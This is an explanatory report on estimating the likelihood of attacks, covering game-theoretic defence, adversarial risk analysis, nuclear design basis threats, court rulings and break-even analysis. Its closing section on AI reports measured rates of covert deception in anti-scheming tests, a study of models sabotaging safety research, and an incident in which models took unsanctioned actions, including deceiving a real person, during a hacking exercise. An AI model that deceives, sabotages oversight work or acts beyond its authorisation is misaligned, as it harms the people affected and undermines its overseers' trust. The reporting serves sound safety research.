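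Brown and colleagues conclude from the model that the defender should advertise clean-up measures that would reduce every attack by about the same proportion, because they may discourage attackers and will not redirect them to a different attack. If a measure works well against only one attack, the defender may do better to hide it, so that the attacker chooses the attack the defender can handle.

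### Choosing at random

Both sides in that example spread their effort because a predictable opponent is easy to exploit. In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan that chooses between actions at random, with set probabilities. A smaller game shows where the probabilities come from.

A defender has one guard and two buildings, worth 10 and 4. An attacker will strike one of the buildings. If the guard is there, the attack fails. Otherwise, the defender loses the building's full value.

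| | Attacker strikes the first | Attacker strikes the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the first | 0 | 4 |
| Guard at the second | 10 | 0 |

If the guard always stood at the first building, the attacker would strike the second and the defender would lose 4. If the guard is instead at the first building with probability g, the expected yield is 10 × (1 − g) from an attack there and 4 × g from an attack on the second. The defender minimises the larger of the two by making them equal, at g = 10/14, or about 71 per cent. The expected loss is then 40/14, or about 2.86, wherever the attacker strikes.

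Similar reasoning gives the attacker's plan. If he strikes the first building with probability s, the defender loses an average of 4 × (1 − s) if the guard is at the first building and 10 × s if the guard is at the second. These losses are equal when s = 4/14, or about 29 per cent. He strikes the more valuable building less often because the guard is usually there.

The 29 per cent is a result of the calculation, and it changes with the defences. Suppose the defender reinforces the first building, so that a successful attack there causes a loss of 5 instead of 10. The same steps now put the guard there with probability 5/9 and the attacker with probability 4/9, or 44 per cent. The attacker is now more likely to choose this building because the defender strengthened it and moved the guard away more often. The reinforcement still helps the defender, since the expected loss falls to about 2.22.

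The 29 per cent is a weak forecast because, once the defender guards the first building 71 per cent of the time, the attacker does equally well at either building and has no reason to prefer 29 per cent to any other figure. But the defender doesn't need to know what he will do, because she can work out the 71 per cent from the value of the buildings, and her expected loss is 2.86 whichever building he attacks. If she relied on a forecast instead, her loss would depend on whether it was right.

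#### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport put this idea into practice in 2007 with ARMOR, a program developed by researchers at the University of Southern California. They began using it to decide when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to send dog teams to. The program weights each location by how much harm an attack there would do, assumes that an attacker can watch the patrols before choosing a target, and draws each day's schedule at random with the resulting probabilities. People tend to fall into patterns when they try to make up random schedules, so the program is useful even if the values it works from are rough.

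There is little evidence that this prevents attacks. Officers have found guns in cars at the checkpoints, but they might have found as many with a schedule drawn up by hand. A gunman killed a security officer in one of the terminals in November 2013, but neither that attack nor the years without one is strong evidence about whether the patrols work. Researchers can test randomised patrols more convincingly against frequent offences such as fare dodging on trains, though fare dodgers probably don't study the inspectors as carefully as a terrorist would study the police.

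### Smallpox and uncertain costs

In the two-building game, everyone knows what the buildings are worth, but the costs of a biological attack are guesses. In *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, the committee's third alternative, Banks and Anderson solve the game many times with different guesses and count how often each result occurs.

Banks and Anderson use the American debate of 2002 about smallpox as their example. The government had four options: stockpile vaccine, stockpile it and add a system for detecting outbreaks, do both and vaccinate about 500,000 key staff such as emergency workers, or offer vaccination to nearly everyone. The terrorists could do nothing, make one small attack or attack several cities. Each combination of choices has a cost, which gives a table of 12 costs. Some parts of these costs were known, such as a $512 million contract for new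 vaccine. For the others, Banks and Anderson talked to experts and chose a range. For example, they expected the detection system to raise about 60 false alarms in five years, at around $500,000 each.

A computer then drew a complete table of costs at random and found the best defence for it, repeating this 100 times under each of two rules. The first is minimax, the rule from the two-building game, under which the defender prepares for the most damaging response. The second uses a probability for each kind of attack. Banks and Anderson supplied three versions of these probabilities themselves.

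| Rule | Stockpile only | Add detection | Add key staff | Vaccinate nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9 | 24 | 26 | 41 |
| Lowest expected cost, moderate chance of attack | 96 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest expected cost, high chance | 15 | 29 | 40 | 16 |
| Lowest expected cost, low chance | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are the number of runs, out of 100, in which each defence was best. Under minimax no defence was clearly best, so the calculation did not settle the question. Banks and Anderson thought this left officials free to use their own judgement. Minimax also tends to favour mass vaccination, presumably because an attacker who wants to maximise American costs never chooses to do nothing.

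Under the other rule, the result depends on the probability of an attack. With only a stockpile in place, the chance of any smallpox attack over about five years is 2 per cent in the low version, 5 per cent in the moderate one and 30 per cent in the high one. Stockpiling wins easily at 2 and 5 per cent, so an official would not need to know which of those was right. At 30 per cent it nearly always loses. The game therefore still needed a probability of attack, but it showed roughly how precise that probability had to be.

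Banks and Anderson present the work as an illustration and acknowledge its limits. In their analysis, terrorists can use only smallpox, although a group that found the country vaccinated might turn to truck bombs. Some inputs are also inconsistent, with a life valued at $750,000 in one part of the paper and $2.86 million in another.

### The exchange between Kadane, Larkey and Harsanyi

The two rules in the smallpox study go back to a disagreement about what game theory is for. In 1982 the statistician Joseph Kadane and the political scientist Patrick Larkey argued in *Management Science* that a player needs only to assign a probability to each of her opponent's options. She can then pick the action with the best expected result, as she would if she were uncertain about the weather. They held that equilibrium calculations may help her assign those probabilities but have no special authority.

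John Harsanyi replied to Kadane and Larkey in the same issue. He argued that a player who believes her opponent is rational cannot assign whatever probabilities she likes to his actions, because his rationality restricts what he will do. Harsanyi thought the purpose of game theory was to work out that restriction, and that Kadane and Larkey had abandoned that task.

Suppose the defender of the two buildings thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the attacker will strike the first. Kadane and Larkey would have her keep the guard there all the time, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, which is much better than 2.86. Harsanyi would object that an intelligent attacker who can follow this reasoning would strike the second building instead, and she would lose 4.

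Harsanyi's objection is strong when the attacker can watch the guard or reconstruct the defender's thinking, but much weaker when he cannot or when the defender has good evidence about him. If she knows from an informer that he has already bought plans of the first building, she would be foolish to ignore this just because an ideally rational attacker would have chosen at random. However, Kadane and Larkey never explained where her 60 per cent should come from. Rios and Rios Insua's *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* identifies this as the recurring difficulty with Kadane and Larkey's approach.

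### Adversarial risk analysis

David Banks, who co-wrote the smallpox study, developed adversarial risk analysis with David Rios Insua and Jesus Rios to supply the missing probabilities. They advise one side and give it beliefs about the other, as Kadane and Larkey do, and they derive those beliefs from Harsanyi's assumption that the opponent is pursuing his own aims. Because the defender is unsure what these aims are, she states how likely she thinks various possibilities are and works out what the opponent would do in each case.

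In the two-building game, suppose the guard is at the first building 10/14 of the time and the attacker knows it. The second building is worth 4 to the attacker. The defender doesn't know what the first is worth to the attacker, and considers every value between 2 and 14 equally likely. If it is worth V, the attacker expects V × 4/14 from attacking it and 4 × 10/14 from attacking the second, so he attacks the first only if V is more than 10. Values from 10 to 14 make up 1/3 of the range, so that is the probability that he attacks the first building. If the guard spent equal time at each building, the attacker would attack the first whenever V was more than 4, and the probability would be 5/6.

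Real problems are too complicated to solve by hand, so the analyst simulates them:

1. The defender states how she values each outcome and how likely each attack is to succeed against each defence.
2. She states ranges for what the attacker values, what he thinks his chances are and what he expects her to do.
3. A computer draws one set of values from these ranges, calculates the attack that would suit him best, and repeats this thousands of times.
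4. The proportion of draws in which he chooses an attack becomes its probability, and she picks the defence with the best expected result.

In an example from Rios and Rios Insua, American officials must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. They think it 80 per cent likely that the threat comes from one kind of terrorist and 20 per cent likely that it comes from another. In 10,000 draws for each kind, the first tried to hijack a plane 84 per cent of the time and the second 39 per cent. The overall probability of an attempted hijacking is therefore 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39, or 0.75. On the officials' scale, where 100 is the best outcome, using marshals scores 74.0 and not using them scores 45.9.

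The 75 per cent figure comes largely from the invented ranges. A failed hijacking scores 0 for the first kind of terrorist, and staying at home scores between 0 and 50, most likely near the bottom, so he has little to lose by trying. But the decision does not need a precise figure, because with the officials' values, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31 per cent. A defender who calculates this threshold first can see whether a more careful estimate could change the decision.

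Step 2 is difficult because the attacker's choice depends on whether he expects marshals, which depends on what he thinks the officials believe about him, and so on without end. Standard game theory avoids this regress by assuming common knowledge, that is, that each side knows the other's values and beliefs, or at least agrees on how likely the possibilities are. Rios and Rios Insua reasonably call this unrealistic for terrorists, who try to conceal exactly these things. They follow the chain for as many steps as the defender has information, put a deliberately vague probability at the end, and check whether a different one would change the advice. For the second kind of terrorist, they barely follow the chain and assume that he thinks marshals are about 75 per cent likely.

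#### Gaining from the attacker's mistakes

Another of their examples shows what a defender can gain, and what she risks, by using her beliefs. She has secretly divided her resources equally between two sites, so an attack on either has a 50 per cent chance of failing. She thinks the attacker overestimates how much she has at site 1. He will see any resources she moves, but not how she first divided them.

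According to the simulation, she should move 15 per cent of the total resources from site 1 to site 2. Site 1 then has 35 per cent, but the attacker still believes it is the stronger site, and he strikes site 2 with a probability of 94 per cent. The chance that the attack fails is 0.94 × 0.65 + 0.06 × 0.35, or about 63 per cent, up from 50 per cent before the move. If she has misjudged him and he strikes site 1, the chance is 35 per cent. The move is worth making if she is more than 50 per cent sure that he will strike site 2.

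Rios and Rios Insua mention a study that applied the method to a shipowner protecting a vessel from pirates off Somalia. They concede that problems with hundreds of decisions and many kinds of attacker would become intractable without further simplification.

### A comparison on container screening

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other techniques to the same illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. It compared each technique's assumptions, the probabilities it required and the level of risk it estimated.

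Estimating an attacker's choices directly is hard, particularly because he adapts to the defences. Adversarial risk analysis and similar methods break the task into smaller questions. Instead of asking how likely a smuggler is to use a port that has installed detectors, an analyst can ask how good he believes the detectors are and how much he would lose if they found his cargo. In the resulting model, he moves to another port, so the risk shifts there too.

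This is a good argument that the newer methods organise an expert's thinking better, but it is not evidence that they predict better, because the problem was illustrative and there were no real attacks to compare with the answers. Parnell had also chaired the committee that recommended such methods. The forecasting tournaments described earlier would be a fairer test if some forecasters worked from a model of each government's aims and others answered directly.

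### Attackers who make mistakes

DHS had objected that models of this kind assume an attacker who knows which choices will do the most damage. An attacker who has the facts may still fail to choose the best option. Banks and Anderson acknowledge that a good deal of psychological research indicates that people do not behave as classical game theory assumes. Rios and Rios Insua answer that studies of terrorism support a modest kind of rationality, in which groups use their limited resources where they can do serious damage with a good chance of success. That is plausible, but it does not mean a group can distinguish between two attacks of nearly equal value.

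Economists have a standard way to describe somebody who usually chooses well and sometimes doesn't. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it to game theory in 1995 under the name quantal response. The probability of each option is proportional to

e^(λ × expected payoff)

where λ measures how sensitive he is to differences in payoff. If λ is 0, he chooses blindly, and if it is very large, he nearly always takes the best option. Suppose the guard divides the time equally between the two buildings, so that attacks on them are worth 5 and 2. A perfect attacker always strikes the first. One with λ = 0.5 strikes it 82 per cent of the time.

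Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema later proposed a simpler rule for terrorism, in which the probability of each attack is proportional to its expected value for the attacker. If two attacks have expected values of 5 and 2, the first has a probability of 5/7, or 71 per cent. Rios and Rios Insua criticise the rule because a rational attacker would always choose the better option. Their criticism is fair if the rule is meant to describe an ideal attacker whose values the defender doesn't know, but the rule is no less plausible than quantal response as a description of an attacker who makes mistakes.

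The different models disagree about the same attacker facing the same guard, who is at the first building 10/14 of the time:

| Assumption about the attacker | Probability that he strikes the first building |
|---|---|
| He plays the equilibrium strategy | 29% |
| He values the first building at anything from 2 to 14 | 33% |
| He values the buildings at 10 and 4 but makes mistakes | 50% |

The last figure is 50 per cent for any λ, because with this guard the attacker values the two attacks equally. The defender's expected loss is 2.86 in all three rows. An analyst could therefore place the guard without settling on an attack probability, but would have trouble choosing one to publish.

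A defender who is confident that the attacker makes mistakes can do slightly better. Against an attacker with λ = 0.5, she should keep the guard at the first building about 78 per cent of the time, which reduces her expected loss to 2.76. If he makes no mistakes, he will strike the second building and her expected loss will be 3.12. She stands to gain about a third as much as she stands to lose. In laboratory games run at the University of Southern California, with volunteers as the attackers, defences that allowed for mistakes did better than those that assumed a perfect opponent. The volunteers played for small sums and had little time to prepare, so they may have made more mistakes than a group that plans an attack for years.

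All these methods still need someone to judge what terrorists want, what they know, what they can do and how carefully they choose. This is better than judging their choices directly, mainly because a defence affects these factors less than it affects the choice. A group's reasons for wanting to kill people will probably be the same after the government buys a vaccine, so the analyst can keep that estimate and recalculate the probability of an attack.

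Some of the new questions are also easier to investigate. Al-Qaeda's small anthrax programme of 1999 never obtained a dangerous strain, so a model in which the group simply picked the deadliest agent would have been badly wrong about it. An analyst who knew the programme's budget could have ruled out most of the options without judging how likely the group was to attack.

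## Postulating an attacker's capability instead of a likelihood

It is often easier to find out what a group could do than what it will do, so nuclear regulators base their security rules on what attackers could do. They write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers an operator must prepare for, whether or not anyone expects an attack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979 and requires plants to defend against them "with high assurance".

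### How governments write and use a design basis threat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out a procedure in its 2021 guidance, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. A government first collects what its intelligence services, police, customs officers and plant operators know about possible attackers. It looks at past attacks on nuclear sites and other infrastructure, and considers credible capabilities that no attacker has yet shown. Officials record about 20 features of each group, including its size, weapons, explosives, money, computer skills, helpers inside the plant and willingness to die.

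Officials then remove the groups that could not cause an unacceptable release of radiation. They ignore the plant's existing defences when judging this. Otherwise they might drop a group because the present fence would stop it, and the operator might later take down the fence because no attacker left in the description would require it. Officials may also remove groups that have neither the motive nor the intention to attack, but the IAEA advises caution if such a group is highly capable.

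Officials turn the remaining groups into a few types of attacker. Each type has to be a realistic combination of capabilities, so officials should not simply give it the best weapons of one group and the best hackers of another. They may make the attackers stronger, to allow for gaps in the intelligence or for threats that grow over time, or weaker, if the cost of protection would be disproportionate. Finally, they adapt the description to the site.

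The state also has to decide which attackers are its responsibility. A company's guards can reasonably be expected to stop a small armed gang, but not a foreign commando unit with air support. The IAEA recommends setting a threshold of capability above which the state has the main duty to respond, though the operator may still have to help. The state sets the threshold by weighing cost and disruption to the plant, among other things.

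The American rule, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), describes attackers who want to release radiation through sabotage or steal material for a bomb. In both cases they are well trained, "willing to kill or be killed", and know which equipment to target. They may attack in one or more groups, through one or more entrances. They have automatic weapons with silencers, portable explosives, vehicles for land and water, and help from an insider who may open doors, disable alarms or join the fighting. The plant must also withstand vehicle bombs arriving by land and water, an internal threat and a cyber attack.

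The public text omits the number of attackers, since a group that knew the number could bring more. It also omits attacks by aircraft. The NRC has dealt with those separately, and a March 2009 rule required reactors to have procedures for specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

Each operator turns the description into scenarios for its own site, such as an assault on the pump house while an accomplice disables the cameras. It designs defences against them and submits a security plan for the regulator to evaluate. The NRC (2007) describes the design basis threat as the basis for these site-specific strategies. American guards also defend their plants against teams of mock attackers, who try to reach vital equipment. Such exercises can reveal a weakness that nobody noticed in the plan, but guards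 who know an exercise is coming are probably more alert than usual.

The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after an attack anywhere that changes officials' view of what is possible. For sudden changes, it recommends alert levels agreed in advance, with extra measures at each level. It may also be worth designing a new plant to withstand stronger attackers than today's, because thicker walls are cheaper to build at the start than to add later.

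### Conditional risk

Engineers need a way to calculate how well a plant would do against the postulated attackers. They use the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula, but set the probability of attack to 1. The result is the conditional risk, meaning the loss to expect if somebody does attack:

Conditional risk = (1 − P(I) × P(N)) × C

P(I), the probability of interruption, is the chance that guards reach the attackers before they finish. P(N), the probability of neutralisation, is the chance that guards who arrive in time defeat them. C is the consequence of a successful attack. If P(I) is 0.9 and P(N) is 0.8, the guards stop the attack with probability 0.72, so it succeeds with probability 0.28. If success would kill 1,000 people, the conditional risk is 280 expected deaths per attack.

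The probability of interruption, P(I), depends on timing. Suppose the attackers need five minutes to get from the fence to the vault and finish their work, and guards arrive three minutes after an alarm. A sensor on the fence detects the attackers 60 per cent of the time. Another on the building's outer door, which they reach with four minutes to go, detects them 75 per cent of the time. If the sensors fail independently, both miss with probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so P(I) is 0.9. A sensor on the vault door would not raise P(I), however good it is, because by then the attackers need only one more minute and the guards need three.

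A vault door that takes an extra two and a half minutes to cut through would change this. The guards could now respond in time to an alarm at the vault, and if the sensor there works 90 per cent of the time, P(I) rises to 0.99. The same formula gives the value of other changes:

| Situation | P(I) | P(N) | Share of the consequence remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present defences | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28% |
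| Stronger vault door | 0.99 | 0.8 | 21% |
| More capable guards | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% |
| Present defences, but an insider disables the fence sensor | 0.75 | 0.8 | 40% |

Testers can measure some of these inputs directly, by timing how long it takes to cut through a door or walking past a sensor a hundred times to see how often it responds. The outcome of a gunfight is harder to estimate, so P(N) is usually the less reliable number.

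The last row of the table shows that the attackers' choices still matter. An analyst who assumed that they would come over the fence without help would report 28 per cent, but under the American rule they may have help from an insider. The analyst therefore has to look for the worst plan that the postulated attackers could carry out. This is a form of the worst-case rule that Brown and Cox recommended, limited to the cases that fall within the design basis threat.

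Conditional risk works well for comparing two improvements to the same plant, because the probability of an attack multiplies both sides and cancels out. The exception is when one improvement would deter more attackers than the other. Conditional risk works less well for comparing different plants. A manager who spends the budget on the plant with the larger conditional risk is acting as if attackers were equally likely to choose any plant, which may be wrong if one is beside a capital city and another is in a desert.

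### The 2011 study of the US nuclear weapons complex

The US Department of Energy spent $550 million protecting its nuclear weapons and weapons material in 2002 and about $930 million in 2010, according to the press notice *Risk-based approaches to security at DOE nuclear weapons facilities* (2011). Congress wanted to know whether probabilistic risk assessment could help the department spend the money better. The department already used a design basis threat, and the National Academies said the committee's task was to advise on how to augment it.

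The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against using probabilistic risk assessment to design security for the weapons complex "at this time". Its reason was that analysts have no comprehensive basis for defining the strategies an attacker might use or the probabilities that those strategies would succeed. More precise figures would therefore not significantly improve the planning.

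This objection is broader than the usual one about the probability of attack, because it also affects P(I) and P(N), which together give an attacker's chance of success. An analyst can estimate both for a plan on the list, such as an assault through the main gate, but not for a plan that nobody has thought of. The 28 per cent in the earlier example therefore covers only known plans. A design basis threat has the same weakness, because operators derive their scenarios from it and can miss one.

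The committee criticised the department's scenarios and recommended a wider range of them. It said planners should list specific things the security system is meant to prevent, see the site as an attacker would, and track what outsiders can learn about it. It also recommended studying the defences as one system, since a new fence, for instance, may be of little use if the guards' radios fail in the building behind it. Risk analysts already use such techniques, and the committee wanted the department to adopt them without the final multiplication.

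The committee added that no method of risk analysis can determine how much nuclear security should cost, because the government has to decide how much risk to accept, partly on grounds that are not technical. This is true, but officials still have to choose a budget, and the committee did not offer them another way to work out whether $930 million was too much. Its advice is also hard for outsiders to check, because it judged its findings too sensitive to publish and the public version contains mainly the recommendations.

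### Whether an environmental review may ignore an attack

American courts have had to decide whether a government agency can leave an attack out of its analysis because nobody can give it a probability. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major decisions, but doesn't tell them what to decide.

#### Diablo Canyon

In December 2001 the Pacific Gas and Electric Company applied to build a storage facility for used fuel at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. A local group, the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider what would happen if terrorists attacked the facility. The NRC refused. It argued that an attack was too remote from the licensing decision, that the risk could not be determined and so any analysis would be meaningless, that the law did not require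 a study of the worst case, and that a public review was the wrong place for security secrets.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the NRC's arguments for leaving terrorism out of its environmental review of a spent-fuel store. The judges held that the NRC could study likely methods of attack, the store's weak points and possible releases of radiation without knowing how likely an attack was. "Precise quantification is therefore beside the point," they wrote. They noted that the NRC already did this kind of work, since it required nuclear plants to prepare for a design basis threat.

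That argument is strong, because the NRC could hardly call a study of hypothetical attacks meaningless while making operators spend money on the results of such studies. The judges were less convincing when they added that the NRC had not shown the risk to be unquantifiable. They cited the government's national terrorism alert system and a commercial index of terrorism, but neither gives the probability of an attack on one fuel store in California.

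The judges also had to judge likelihood, though only very roughly. They accepted that an agency may ignore effects that are "remote and highly speculative", and that it must take a hard look at a risk only if it is "not insignificant". In 1988 the same court had let the Air Force ignore nuclear war in its review of an emergency radio network. The judges treated terrorism differently because the NRC was reviewing its security from top to bottom, and so evidently did not think the danger negligible.

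Pacific Gas and Electric asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. One question in the Justice Department's brief, *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, was whether the NRC must consider an attack whose risk is "not sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The Court declined to hear the case in 2007.

The victory changed little in practice. The Ninth Circuit had left the NRC free to choose its method and to keep sensitive details secret. The NRC supplemented its review, and the Mothers for Peace challenged the supplement too but lost in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the court applied the 2006 ruling to a Navy site in San Diego and found the Navy's review adequate.

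#### Oyster Creek

New Jersey raised a similar issue when the owner of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant asked to run it for another 20 years. The state wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the plant and ways of limiting the damage. The Third Circuit ruled against the state in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009).

The judges gave two reasons, either of which would have been enough. First, they found no close causal link between renewing the licence and the effects of an attack. The NRC had argued that the risk of terrorism depends on political, social and economic factors outside the licensing process. Second, they found that the NRC had already considered the effects of an attack. Its 1996 general study of licence renewals had concluded that sabotage would cause no worse core damage or radiation release than a severe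 accident, and New Jersey had offered no evidence against this.

Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) described the result as a split between the two courts, which is right as far as causation goes. The courts disagreed about how to apply a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on the Three Mile Island plant. Residents had argued that restarting a reactor would harm their mental health because they feared an accident, and the Supreme Court found the link too weak. The Ninth Circuit thought this ruling applied to the link between a physical risk and its effect on people, not to the link between a licence and an attack. The Third Circuit required a reasonably close causal link between a licence and an attack as well.

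The courts disagreed far less about probability. The Third Circuit did not rule that an agency may ignore an attack just because it cannot quantify the risk. Its second reason even fits the Ninth Circuit's view, because the NRC had assessed the consequences of sabotage without a numerical probability. The 1996 study acknowledged that the threat "cannot be accurately quantified" and said that sabotage was not reasonably expected.

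An accident is a reasonable stand-in for an attack when estimating the size of a release, if engineers have checked that attackers could not cause a larger one, such as by breaching the containment and disabling the pumps together. But how much to spend on limiting the damage also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a severe accident has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a filter that would prevent $10 billion of contamination costs $150,000 a year. Counting only accidents, the filter saves an average of $100,000 a year, which is less than it costs. If sabotage that leads to the same release is just as likely as the accident, the filter saves an average of $200,000 a year and is worth buying.

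The legal position may now be moving in the NRC's favour. According to Power Magazine, the Supreme Court narrowed environmental reviews in May 2025, ruling that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects outside its control. The NRC could argue that attackers' decisions are just as far outside its control, although an attack is not a separate project. In 2026 the NRC also proposed limiting its reviews to radiological effects, according to Holland & Knight (2026). That change would not by itself exclude attacks, since New Jersey and the Mothers for Peace were both worried about the release of radiation.

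### Deciding how strong the attacker should be

A power plant that can defeat ten attackers may fail against twenty, so officials have to choose how many it must be able to defeat. They cannot choose from capability alone, because a large enough army could overrun any plant. They have to exclude some attackers who could succeed, and one reason for excluding them is that such an attack seems too unlikely.

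The IAEA tells officials to characterise the likelihood of what attackers might do, to consider motives as well as abilities, and to weigh the cost of protection against the harm from an attack. A design basis threat therefore includes a judgement of probability. Officials make that judgement once, when they decide which threats the operator must protect against, so the operator doesn't need to estimate a probability.

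This makes the method tolerant of error in one respect. If officials think an assault by eight people has a 1 per cent chance in a given year and the true figure is 0.1 per cent, the plant's defences stay the same as long as eight is below the line in both cases. In the expected-loss formula, the same mistake would change the value of every fence and guard by a factor of ten. But the line is abrupt. An operator who must defeat ten attackers has no prime responsibility for an eleventh, although a group of eleven is hardly less likely than a group of ten.

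Cost can also influence where officials draw the line and how strictly they enforce it. In June 2026 the NRC proposed a large revision of its security rules, after a presidential order to rewrite its regulations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) claims that the revision would let owners greatly weaken their protection to save money. The dispute is partly about likelihood, because the savings are worthwhile only if any extra risk is small.

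### The complaint about bioterrorism planning

Planning from capability can go wrong if officials overlook real attackers. In *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argued that assessments of bioterrorism had concentrated on technology, vulnerabilities and the worst that could happen, and had paid little attention to what terrorists were known to want or be able to do. Its early example was the list of dangerous agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew up in 1999.

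The group quoted the director of the National Counterproliferation Center, an American intelligence office, who told Congress in 2006 that focusing on technology alone leads people to imagine "nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality". Al-Qaeda's small anthrax programme of 1999 supports his claim.

The group made the same criticism of DHS's 2006 assessment, but this was only partly fair, since DHS did ask experts which agents terrorists would choose. The group was more justified in saying that the assessment gave no idea how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other forms of terrorism or with natural epidemics.

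The usual answer to the complaint is that intelligence is too scarce to plan on, and the group mostly agrees. It calls the approach "understandable and to some extent necessary", because officials know little about terrorists' plans and need some insurance against catastrophe. A government that waits for evidence of a capable terrorist group may also start too late, because such a group can recruit a microbiologist in a few weeks, while a new vaccine takes years to develop.

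This answer justifies some preparation against attackers who do not yet exist, but it cannot show how much. The same reasoning would support a vaccine for every agent on the list, a detector in every station and a guard on every water supply. The IAEA's procedure partly addresses this problem because, unlike a bare list of deadly organisms, it begins with intelligence about real groups and screens them for motive. But it produces a separate standard for each kind of site, while a government with one budget has to compare spending on a nuclear plant's security with spending on a vaccine programme.

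### Break-even analysis

An official who has no estimate of the probability of an attack can use break-even analysis to work out how high it would have to be for a defence to justify its cost. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have applied this method to many American security measures.

Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and would halve the loss from an attack that would otherwise cost $10 billion. Each attack would then cost $5 billion less. The measure pays for itself if

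probability of attack × $5 billion > $100 million

or, in other words, if the probability is above 2 per cent a year. That is one attack in 50 years. The official does not have to estimate the probability itself, only to say whether it is above or below 2 per cent.

Sometimes this is easy. If the measure paid only with an attack every other year, and no such attack had ever happened, most officials would reject it. If it paid with one attack in 100,000 years, most would accept it. But the threshold may also fall in the range where nobody has a firm opinion, and it depends heavily on the size of the loss:

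| Loss from an attack without the measure | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20% |
| $10 billion | 2% |
| $100 billion | 0.2% |

An official who is unsure whether an attack would cost $10 billion or $100 billion is therefore unsure whether the threshold is 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent. Past records will not help much either, since even 50 years without an attack is weak evidence about probabilities in this range.

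The calculation also assumes that the measure does not divert attackers to other targets. If it does, and the extra damage there averages $2.5 billion per attack, the net saving halves and the threshold rises to 4 per cent.

Break-even analysis can also reveal the judgement implicit in a design basis threat. Suppose that preparing a plant for 20 attackers instead of 10 would cost another $30 million a year, and that a group of 20 would otherwise succeed and cause a loss of $10 billion. A regulator who rejects the higher number purely because of the cost is acting as if the probability of such an attack were below 0.3 per cent a year. Publishing that figure would let others challenge it. If the regulator instead rejects the higher number because soldiers will deal with larger groups, the decision doesn't imply any such probability, but someone should check how quickly the soldiers can arrive.

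The same arithmetic helps to divide money between threats. Suppose another measure, against a different kind of attack, also costs $100 million a year but would save $20 billion per attack. It breaks even if the annual probability of that attack is 0.5 per cent. If the budget covers only one of the two measures, the second is the better choice as long as the attack it guards against is more than a quarter as likely as the other attack.

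## Estimating how likely an AI system is to deceive

An AI system is in some ways easier to study than a terrorist group. Its developer can put a thousand copies in the same situation, count how many deceive somebody, then change one detail and count again. Researchers can often read the model's written reasoning, and the developer can retrain a model that behaves badly. They can measure, at least in tests, the kind of frequency that the government's bioterrorism analysts had to ask experts to guess.

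### Measured rates

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, for instance by hiding that it broke a rule. Across 26 sets of tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13 per cent of the time and the smaller o4-mini 8.7 per cent. After the researchers trained both models to reason about written principles against deception before acting, the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent.

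These figures are probably the closest to a measured rate of strategic deception. But the researchers designed the situations to elicit covert actions, so 13 per cent is not the rate in ordinary use. They also used covert action as a proxy for scheming, though a model can hide something without having a goal of its own.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The study was run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Some of the tasks would have made a model less inclined to protect itself, or changed its values, and each task offered ways to do the work badly on purpose. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage, but people who reviewed a sample of these judged every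 one a false alarm. Two of the models, both made by Anthropic, often refused the work openly, which is disobedience but not deception.

A later test had a worse result. In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

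| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Only some of the 19 actions were deception. Scientific American reports that AISI called one sequence by Mythos 5 its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person. Other actions interfered with outside systems without authorisation or left material that later agents could reuse. OpenAI points out that nobody had given the agents explicit rules for using the internet, so unclear instructions may explain some of the actions. AISI attributes even the deception to Mythos 5 trying to complete its task. Misleading an outsider for that reason fits the broad definition of strategic deception, but it is not scheming.

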